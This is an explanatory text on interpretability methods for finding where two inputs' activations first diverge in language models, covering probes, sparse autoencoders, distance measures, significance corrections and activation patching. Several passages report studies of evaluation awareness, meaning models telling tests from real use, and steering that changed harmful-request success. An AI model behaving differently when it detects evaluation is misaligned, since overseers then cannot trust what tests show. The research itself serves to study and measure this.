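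A well-designed pair of inputs can separate two explanations that usually predict the same answer. Suppose one multiple-choice question has options A to D and the fourth, D, is correct, while another has options P to S and the second, Q, is correct. A component might hold either the position of the correct option or its letter. Copying the component's activation from the run on the P-to-S question into the run on the A-to-D question should produce "B" if it holds the position and "Q" if it holds the letter. Mueller and colleagues use such pairs to distinguish the two.

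### When format passes for context

Confounds are harder to notice when the inputs are large collections of prompts. Researchers studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, often train probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. The two differ in format as well as purpose, because benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options.

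In March 2026, Devbunova, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), varied context and format independently by assembling four sets of prompts:

| | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning dataset | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

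The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the users' requests. To keep probes from relying on length, Devbunova sampled 1,076 requests that matched the questions in length. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, did the rewriting.

The probes read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt, at ten layers from 8 to 31. Ordinary training used only benchmark questions and casual requests. Paired training used all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

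| Layer | Rewritten requests, ordinary training | Casual evaluation, ordinary training | Rewritten requests, paired training | Casual evaluation, paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 98.6 |
| 16 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 99.1 |
| 24 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 99.5 |
| 31 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 99.5 |

After ordinary training, the probes misclassified almost every rewritten request. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the layout caused the errors. Some rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classed as evaluation from between 55 and 70 percent to about 94 percent. Using the ordinary data to find the first layer that distinguishes tests from real use would probably identify the first layer that detects a benchmark layout instead.

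The study covers one model and only linear probes, and its evidence that the paired probes detected context is weaker. The first line of a MuTual dialogue is everyday conversation and contains little to indicate a test. The deployment prompts in both formats come from ShareGPT, so a paired probe could succeed by recognising ShareGPT's subject matter. Devbunova tested these probes on held-out prompts from the same four sets, which would not reveal this shortcut. Both kinds of probe also classed every prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment.

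Later studies have not settled the question. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four sets to test whether models themselves could classify the prompts. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.622, where AUROC is the chance that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt, and guessing gives 0.5. But on another dataset, their probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing changes the wording but can leave differences in subject matter, so this result doesn't rule out every confound.

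A tighter design changes only the framing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that described the other speaker either as "a real user" or as "an AI evaluator". If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two versions of pair $i$, the average difference is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

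This direction separated user chats from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. But the chats and benchmark prompts probably differ in format as well, so format could explain some of the separation even if the training pairs were chosen carefully.

### From whole layers to single features

Copying the entire residual stream after a layer only reproduces the shifted run, but copying it at a single token position is informative. In the good pair, the difference enters at the ninth token and must reach the last token by the final layer, because the model predicts the next word there. Testing each layer and position shows roughly at which layer the difference reaches the last token.

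Testing attention heads can identify which component moved the information. Zhang and Nanda describe "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the correct name from the last token and copy it. Individual neurons are smaller units, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that both heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread across layers. We can therefore know exactly which neuron changed without knowing what the change means.

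One proposed reason is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, as long as few features are active at once. For example, two neurons can represent three features with these directions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

If an input shift turns feature 2 off and feature 3 on, the first neuron stays at −0.5 and the second goes from 0.87 to −0.87. Comparing neurons would show one changed value, while comparing features would show that feature 3 had replaced feature 2.

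Researchers can find a direction by averaging over contrast pairs, as Heidari and colleagues did, but this only finds properties they already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that, in the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and then reconstructs the activation as $\hat h$:

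$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most strengths at zero. In the example, suppose $\sigma$ is ReLU, the biases are zero, and the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the three directions. The SAE then correctly represents (−0.5, 0.87) as feature 2 alone. But if features 1 and 2 are both on, it gives each a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so the method works better when features rarely occur together.

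SAE features can give more precise answers than neurons, but the features depend on how the SAE was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a smaller dictionary and a different matching rule. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but some features almost never reappeared.

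Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing these unstable features had little effect on predictions. Together, the features also covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, though each SAE divided it differently. Two investigators using different SAEs could therefore name different features as the first to change but agree on the region where the change occurred.

An SAE can also miss the change altogether, because its reconstruction is imperfect and part of the difference between two runs may lie in what it leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features. Inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also note that SAEs trained on general text often lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one.

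Mueller and colleagues compared several units by copying them between runs. In one test, they checked whether each unit encoded the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage of copies that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| Unit copied | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
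| Learned directions | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |

Here "neurons" means single coordinates of the residual stream, and principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The learned directions were trained to optimise the results of such copies. The SAE features did worse than neurons, so a unit that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily better for locating a cause. Linear directions may not be the best unit either, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods.

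Smaller units also produce more chance findings because there are more of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. If each unit had a 1 percent chance of leaving its null band without any relevant change, a search at one token position would flag about one head and 369 neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller units only once the coarse search has narrowed the location.

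### How many inputs to compare

One pair of inputs is enough to explain why a model treated those two inputs differently, just as Zeller needed only two runs to explain a compiler crash, but it isn't enough to show how the model usually performs a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for circuits, the sets of internal connections that contribute most to a behaviour. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups, so an average over all the prompts couldn't describe either group well.

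Other results suggest that wording often matters less. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.80 between circuits after paraphrasing the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary kept all its components on altered prompts and changed only by gaining connections. It seems safest to analyse each template separately first, then combine those that give similar results. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow sets of prompts to explore what a component does and wide ones to confirm a proposed circuit.

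Keeping inputs in pairs also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose an activation has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, and its values for the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the difference within a pair is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the variance is a tenth of what it is for unrelated prompts, so unpaired data would need ten times as many inputs for an equally precise average.

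Sometimes the inputs don't come in pairs, as when the operators of a deployed model want to compare this month's requests with last month's. They then have to compare two populations, often with a trusted set as the reference, and balance any irrelevant properties that differ between them. Balancing handles only the properties that someone thought to measure. For example, Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts, but the ordinary probes still relied on the prompts' layout.

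## Comparing activations to find the earliest detectable difference

Once an investigator has chosen the inputs and the internal units, the search for the first detectable difference takes four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the chosen activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, compute a distance between the two runs.
3. Do the same for null pairs, which are pairs of inputs that don't differ in the property under study, and use their distances to set a null band for each layer.
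4. Report the first layer at which the contrast pair's distance leaves the band and stays outside.

The null pairs need as much care as the contrast pair. For example, the property might be whether the first-named or the second-named person gives the milk in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Replacing "store" with "park" makes a null pair, and so does replacing John with Paul in both places, because the first-named person is still the giver. The name change probably produces larger differences at the last token, where the model uses the names to predict the next word. If the band is built only from "park" sentences, a search could flag a layer that responds to any change of name.

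For distances, only the upper edge of the band matters. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, set thresholds for curves over depth by sorting 100 null values at each layer and taking the 96th smallest. A new null value has at most a 5 in 101 chance of exceeding that threshold. If the investigator averages the distance over 50 contrast pairs, each null value should also be an average over 50 pairs, because averages vary less than values from single pairs. Adding pairs therefore narrows the band, so the first detectable difference can move to an earlier layer just because the study used more pairs.

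### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two activation vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_{\text{Euc}} = \lVert h'_\ell - h_\ell \rVert, \qquad d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h'_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h'_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $h_\ell$ comes from the base run and $h'_\ell$ from the shifted run. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so a vector and its double have cosine distance 0, however large the Euclidean distance between them. Ignoring length is often reasonable for the residual stream, because each part of a transformer rescales the stream before using it. Euclidean distance is harder to compare across depths, since the stream's norm usually grows as layers add to it. Dividing the distance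 by $\lVert h_\ell\rVert$ reduces this problem.

A single large coordinate can hide a change from either measure. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of only 0.0001, but the distance is 1 without the first coordinate. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites evidence that a few such coordinates can dominate cosine similarity in language models. Dividing each coordinate by its ordinary variation helps, and Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

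Both distances require the two runs to line up token by token. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that there is no established way to measure the distance between the residual streams of prompts with different lengths. The study tried eight combinations of distance measure and scaling at every layer. Some compared the average activation over all tokens, which discards the order of the tokens and the spread of their activations. Others compared the whole distributions of token activations.

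### Linear probes and the logit lens

A distance gives the size of a change but not its content. A linear probe is more specific. It tests whether a weighted sum of the activations separates inputs with a property from inputs without it. The investigator trains one probe per layer and tests it on new inputs. Heidari and colleagues used as weights the average difference $v_\ell$ between the two halves of their contrast pairs, scaled to length 1. The score of a prompt $x$ is then

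$$s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x) \cdot \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token. Retraining the probes with shuffled labels gives a null band for their accuracy.

Linear probes can miss information that is present in another form. Suppose a layer has two values, each 1 or −1, and the property is whether they match. No weighted sum separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the probe does no better than chance. If the next layer multiplies the two values together, a probe there classifies every case correctly. Probing would therefore place the onset at the second layer, although the first already contained everything needed to compute the property. Probes can also detect information that the network never uses.

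Which layers show a difference also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In Nemotron-49B, Heidari and colleagues separated evaluation prompts from user chats with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but at around chance in the rest. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated the prompts as well. The probe may have relied on format in the early layers. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. A reliable AUROC of 0.3 separates the groups as well as 0.7 does, with the labels reversed, so a search for high values alone would miss such a layer.

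The logit lens needs no training or labels. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does this at an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

This gives a provisional prediction at each depth. A common measure of how far the predictions $P$ and $Q$ of two runs differ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

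$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is 0 for identical predictions and has no upper limit.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) used the logit lens to compare a question with paraphrases that the model got wrong. The correct answer was "Greek", but the model answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to another. At each layer, the study subtracted the log-probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one. In the later layers, the preference for "Greek" strengthened with the original wording but shifted to the wrong answer with the paraphrases. The study presents this as diagnostic evidence and makes no causal claim. The logit lens detects a difference only once it is in a form that $W_U$ maps to different logits, so an early component may well have caused the error without making "film" any more likely at that depth.

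### When distances shrink but predictions diverge

Scott and colleagues compared cosine distance with the logit lens in three models, using words with more than one meaning. One pair of sentences was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". They recorded the activation at "bank" in both sentences. As a control in Llama, they compared matching words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The table shows cosine distances, as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

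| Pairs compared | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings, GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Two meanings, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Two meanings, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Reordered sentences, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the activations moved apart until the middle layers and then partly converged. The logit lens predictions kept diverging, and GPT-2's average KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 and then 16.5. Relying on late-layer cosine distance would therefore understate how differently the model processed the two sentences.

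The method may partly explain the rise in KL divergence. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model's next-token predictions already differed. They also describe multiplying the stream by $W_U$ but don't mention the rescaling that models normally apply just before. If they left it out, the growing length of the stream would by itself make the late predictions more extreme, which would fit the infinite divergences they found in Llama's last layers.

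It is also doubtful how much of the distance reflects the word's meaning. In the first sentence, "river" comes after "bank", and attention draws only on earlier positions, so the activation at "bank" cannot depend on "river". The distance for this pair must therefore come from the different openings, "The" and "I need to go to the". The reordered sentences partly control for this, and if we use them as a null band, the two-meaning pairs are outside it at every layer. But the reordered sentences share all their words, so the band is probably too narrow. A better null pair would use "bank" in its financial sense in two otherwise unrelated sentences.

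Other studies have also found that differences shrink with depth. In *StateSwap* (2026), the activations for two ways of framing multiple-choice questions were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the intermediate layers and less separate later. The fourth step could miss such a difference entirely if "stays outside" meant outside until the last layer, so it is better to require a fixed number of consecutive layers.

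### What a layer inherits and what it adds

A layer's distance can also leave the null band because of something that happened several layers earlier. In both runs, layer $\ell$ computes $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ stands for its attention and MLP parts together. The difference between the runs, $\Delta_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$, therefore becomes

$$\Delta_{\ell+1} = \underbrace{\Delta_\ell}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(h'_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)}_{\text{added}}$$

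Here $h_\ell$ covers all token positions, because attention reads from several at once. If no position differs, the added part is zero, so a layer can only respond to a difference already present in its input.

Suppose the inherited difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the layer adds nothing, the distance stays at 5, which may still fall outside the layer's null band. If the layer adds (0, −4), the distance drops to 3, even though the layer treated the two inputs very differently. To find where the network responds to the change, the investigator should measure the difference each layer adds and give it its own null band. A separate band also accounts for layers that amplify any difference they receive, since they amplify the differences between null pairs too.

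### Removing inherited differences in TTrace

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) deals with inherited differences when comparing two implementations of the same training program. Large models train on many processors at once, and a mistake in the code that divides the work can spoil the result without causing a crash. TTrace gives the divided program and a trusted single-processor version the same weights and data, then compares their intermediate results. Even correct versions round numbers differently, so TTrace needs a threshold to separate rounding differences from mistakes.

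To set the threshold, TTrace runs the trusted version twice, adding tiny random changes to the input the second time. These changes are about as large as the machine epsilon, the relative size of rounding errors in the number format. For each intermediate result, TTrace then computes the relative difference between the two runs, $\lVert A - B\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$. This difference shows how much rounding error to expect at each depth.

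That amount depends on how strongly the layers amplify small differences. If no layer enlarges a difference by more than a factor $C$, the difference after $L$ layers is at most $C^L$ times its original size. Over 32 layers, a difference could grow by a factor of up to about 1.4 if $C = 1.01$, or 21 if $C = 1.1$. Jiang and colleagues prove that $C$ is likely to be close to 1 in a newly initialised transformer, and conclude that relative rounding error should grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In tests with up to 128 layers, the error grew gradually and stayed around the machine epsilon, while the bugs they plotted caused errors about 100 times the epsilon. A trained model may amplify differences more.

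The same method can set a minimum width for any null band, so that rounding error isn't mistaken for a real difference. It can't replace null pairs, because ordinary inputs differ by far more than rounding error.

In one of the bugs, the divided program looked up the wrong word embeddings, so nearly every later layer gave different results even though its own code was correct. To find the source, TTrace overwrites the input of every module in both versions with the same generated numbers. This removes the inherited differences, so only a faulty module can give results that differ by more than rounding error. TTrace detected this bug in 54 seconds, whereas the usual measure of training progress took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent. In all, TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones.

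Overwriting every input would be useless for an input shift. TTrace compares two versions of each module, whose outputs can differ even when their inputs match. In an input shift, both runs use the same $f_\ell$, so matching inputs produce matching outputs at every layer. The investigator can only remove part of the inherited difference, for example by using the base run's values at every position except one, which is a form of activation patching.

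### Why the earliest crossing is usually too early

Suppose a network has 32 layers, the inputs don't differ in the property at all, and each layer still has a 5 percent chance of leaving its null band. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false crossing would be

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

Taking the earliest crossing makes this worse, because any false crossing before the true onset will be mistaken for it. If the true onset is at layer 20, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of the first 19 layers has a false crossing.

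Neuroscientists have the same problem in finding when brain activity starts to differ between two conditions. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) compares several corrections that would also apply to layers.

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of 32 layers then has to pass at 0.16 percent, which takes at least 639 null pairs to measure and can hide weak differences.
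- False discovery rate methods limit the expected share of false positives among the layers flagged. In the most common version, the layer with the $k$-th smallest p-value passes if that value is at most $0.05k/32$. If 12 late layers differ overwhelmingly, the next layer needs only 0.02 instead of 0.0016. Strong late differences therefore make false early ones more likely.
- The maximum-statistic method finds each null pair's largest distance at any layer, after putting the layers on a common scale. It then uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold everywhere, so only about 5 percent of null pairs cross at any layer.
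- Cluster methods add up neighbouring crossings and test the total. They are good at detecting that a difference exists, but they don't control errors about where it starts.

The maximum-statistic method seems the most suitable of these for finding an onset. It works even when layers are correlated, as they are in a transformer, because each layer's residual stream comes mostly from the layer before. This correlation makes the 81 percent chance of a false crossing an overestimate. If the layers were perfectly correlated, the chance would be only 5 percent.

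But correlation also makes false crossings come in runs, so requiring a difference to stay outside the band is less effective at ruling them out. If layers were independent, the chance of three false crossings in a row starting at a given layer would be 1 in 8,000. When neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, one false crossing makes the next much more likely.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues showed how large the resulting error can be. They simulated a network with 65 stages, a correlation of 0.9 between the noise at neighbouring stages, and a weak signal from stage 20 onward. Requiring three consecutive probe scores above the threshold gave an onset at stage 1, while requiring five gave the correct stage, 20. The five-score rule was exactly right partly by luck, because its estimates spread over 22 stages when they resampled the data.

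Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then applied both rules to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. The probes predicted which parts of a protein line its binding pocket. The researchers created null curves by shuffling the labels within each protein and using the same shuffle at all 48 layers, which preserved the correlation between layers. The three-stage rule detected an onset in 12 to 17 percent of these null curves, and the five-stage rule in 4 to 7 percent.

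A model with fewer layers or a different correlation needs its own calibration and may need a number other than five. Null pairs make this calibration easy because each pair already supplies a whole curve over depth. The investigator can apply the complete rule to each null curve, setting the threshold from the other null pairs, and count how often the rule detects an onset.

Rousselet has a more basic objection to all such tests. An onset is a sustained absence of a difference followed by a sustained difference, but failing to detect a difference at the first 19 layers isn't evidence that none exists there. In his simulations, change-point fitting, which estimates the onset directly, did better than testing each point separately.

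### The best layer is not the first layer

Many studies report the layer at which a probe works best, but the difference may arise earlier. Suppose a probe's AUROC at layers 1 to 8 is 0.51, 0.53, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.80, and the null band ends at 0.56. The difference is detectable from layer 3, but the probe works best at layer 7. The best layer is also less certain than it looks, because the highest of several noisy values is often the one that noise raised the most.

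Rahimimovassagh and colleagues add a third measure, the earliest layer to reach 90 percent of the total gain over the first layer. In the example, that is layer 6. They needed this measure because their probes could detect binding pockets at every layer of Boltz-1, so the onset was the first layer for every group of proteins they compared, but the groups differed in how late most of the gain came.

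Nayan and colleagues probed 35 open models for the difference between evaluation and deployment prompts. The layer where probing worked best had a median relative depth of 0.46, or about layer 15 in a model with 32 layers. A weaker signal could be present much earlier, so this isn't necessarily where models begin to distinguish the prompts.

It doesn't show that the layer controls behaviour either. Nayan and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the stream while the model runs. Steering three models at one layer changed their AUROC at telling evaluations from real use by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered its AUROC by up to 0.123 and moved the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Random directions had no such effects. The second test used a different model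 as well as more layers, so we can't tell which of the two made the difference.

Heidari and colleagues did change behaviour by steering at one layer. They scored how openly a model's text shows awareness of being evaluated, on a scale from 0 to 3, and steering raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points across four models. They measured a different behaviour and scaled their steering vectors to the usual size of the activations, so the results don't directly conflict. Single-layer steering evidently can change behaviour, but a high probe score doesn't guarantee that it will.

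### When order by depth and order by token disagree

When a model generates text, the search covers token positions as well as layers. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers. For 27 of the prompts, the same input led to both correct and hallucinated answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes correctly with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon.

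Akarlar then measured how far apart the correct and hallucinated runs were at each layer and token, dividing the distance between the two groups' average activations by the variation within the groups. While the model processed the prompt, the distance was zero at every layer because the inputs were identical. The runs first separated in layers 20 to 27, at the first generated token, and then in the lower layers at later tokens. Searching token by token would therefore find the first difference in the upper third of the network, while searching layer by layer from the bottom, across all tokens, would find it in one of the lowest layers.

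But the lower layers must already have differed at the first generated token. The runs had identical activations at all earlier positions, so any difference in layer 20 had to come from the new token and pass through the layers below. Akarlar's result therefore shows when the separation became large compared with the variation within each group. One possible explanation is that correct answers can begin with different words, which would make the correct runs vary widely in the lower layers at first.

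The measure needs a null band, the range of values expected when the two groups of runs don't differ. By the fifth step, every layer had a value above 50, but each activation consists of 1,536 numbers, and small random differences in all of them add up to a large distance. If the measure divides by the typical variation of a single number, two groups of six runs drawn from the same distribution would still be about 23 apart. Randomly reassigning runs to the two groups would estimate the null band and show how much of the separation is real.

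Akarlar also copied activations from correct runs into hallucinated ones, one layer at a time. This worked best at layer 24, where it corrected 33.3 percent of 24 trials, compared with 10.4 percent for sampling again. The comparison has a p-value of 0.025, but layer 24 was the best of 28 layers, and a Bonferroni correction would require 0.0018, so Akarlar treats the choice of layer as exploratory.

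## Swapping activations to find the earliest difference that affects the output

A component can leave its null band without having any influence on the answer. Activation patching tests for influence by copying part of one run into the other, much as Zeller did with the variables of a crashing compiler. For a contrast pair, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input and on the shifted input, and store the activations and outputs of both runs.
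2. Start the base run again, and replace the activation of one component with its stored value from the shifted run.
3. Let the computation continue, so that every later component works with the replaced value.
4. Compare the new output with the two original ones, then repeat the test for the next component.

In the pair of sentences where John gives the milk in one and Mary gives it in the other, an attention head carries a relevant difference if copying its output from the other run into the base run moves the prediction from "Mary" towards "John".

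The method has several names. In April 2020, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in language models with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to locate factual recall. They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Their peak near layer 16 in GPT-2 XL came from restoring windows of five layers, so it doesn't identify a single layer.

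### Measuring the effect of a swap

Most swaps move the output only part of the way, so researchers usually report a normalised effect:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{shifted}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, usually the difference between two tokens' logits (their scores before softmax). An effect $E$ of 0 means the swap left $m$ unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the shifted run's value. If the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is −3 in the base run, 3 in the shifted run and 0 after the swap, then $E = 0.5$.

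A swap that damages the computation can also score 0.5, because the logit difference is near zero when the model no longer favours any name. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, adds a safeguard for questions with two possible answers. It counts an answer as flipped only if the two answers together still have at least 30 percent of the probability.

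The layer where the effect seems to begin can also depend on how it is measured. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 percent if the token was unlikely, but from 27 to 73 percent if it was already likely. In one example from Heimersheim and Nanda, GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, while the logit difference rises only modestly at that point. They trust the logit difference most, partly because each component adds to it almost independently of the others.

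### Testing in both directions

Copying a shifted value into the base run tests whether one component's difference is sufficient to change the output. Restoring a base value in the shifted run tests whether the difference is necessary for the new output. In the four-unit network, whose output is 0 in the base run and 2 in the shifted run, the two tests agree:

| Unit | Output after copying its shifted value into the base run | Normalised effect | Output after restoring its base value in the shifted run |
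|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| q | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both q and r are sufficient and necessary, so the second test confirms that the first relevant difference is in q.

The tests disagree when an output depends on a combination of units. With the output $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 4)$, copying p or q alone leaves the output at 0, so neither is sufficient, but restoring either one in the shifted run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both are necessary. This is an AND gate. The opposite happens with the output

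$$y = \min\big(1,\ \text{ReLU}(p-2) + \text{ReLU}(q-1)\big)$$

which is an OR gate for these inputs. Copying either unit raises the output from 0 to 1, but restoring either one has no effect because the other is enough. A search that only copies into the base run misses both units of the AND gate, while a search that only restores misses both units of the OR gate.

Papers can seem to contradict each other about whether an activation is necessary or sufficient because they label the runs differently. Heimersheim and Nanda call the run with the behaviour under study "clean" and the other "corrupted", and ask what is sufficient or necessary for the clean behaviour. If the base run is the clean one, copying a shifted value into it tests whether the base value was necessary for the base answer. Relabelling the runs doesn't change the experiment, but components that form an AND gate for the shifted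 answer form an OR gate for the base answer.

Their imagined example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how this affects a search for the first difference. A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination. If the base prompt is two random words, copying the head's output into the base run does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but copying the neuron's activation does. A search for sufficient components would therefore identify the layer 1 neuron as the first relevant difference, although the earlier head was necessary. It is worth running both tests and reporting the earliest sufficient component and the earliest necessary one separately.

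### Departure from one token, arrival at another

The result also depends on which token positions the swap covers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Copying the model's entire state recovered about 100 percent of the effect at all 18 layers, so it could not show where the computation happened. Copying one block of the table at a time was more informative on a task that involved multiplying two inputs. The block for the changed input had the largest effect in layers 0 to 4. The block for the label had almost no effect in the early layers but recovered about 100 percent of it by layer 17.

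To see why the two curves move in opposite directions, suppose one attention head in layer 10 moves the information about an instruction word to the last token, and nothing else does. Swapping the instruction word's activation before layer 10 changes the answer because the head has not yet read it. Swapping it later has no effect because the head has already moved the base run's information, so the first curve falls at layer 10. At the last token, a swap before layer 10 has no effect because the head still adds the base run's information afterward. From layer 10 onward, the swap changes the answer because the swapped-in activation already contains the shifted information, so the second curve rises there.

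Information can also travel in two stages. Suppose one attention head moves it from the changed word to a full stop in layer 8, and another moves it from there to the last token in layer 14. Between those layers, swapping activations at the changed word or the last token doesn't affect the output. Testing only these two positions would therefore make the influence seem to disappear for several layers.

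*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the last token's residual stream for a question about the weather in Tokyo with the one for a greeting. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect on the original prediction's logit rose from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, with no peak in between. The copied stream includes everything that earlier layers wrote, so copying it at a later layer can have a larger effect even if the later layers didn't make the decision. The size of the effect at each layer therefore doesn't show where the model first computed the decision.

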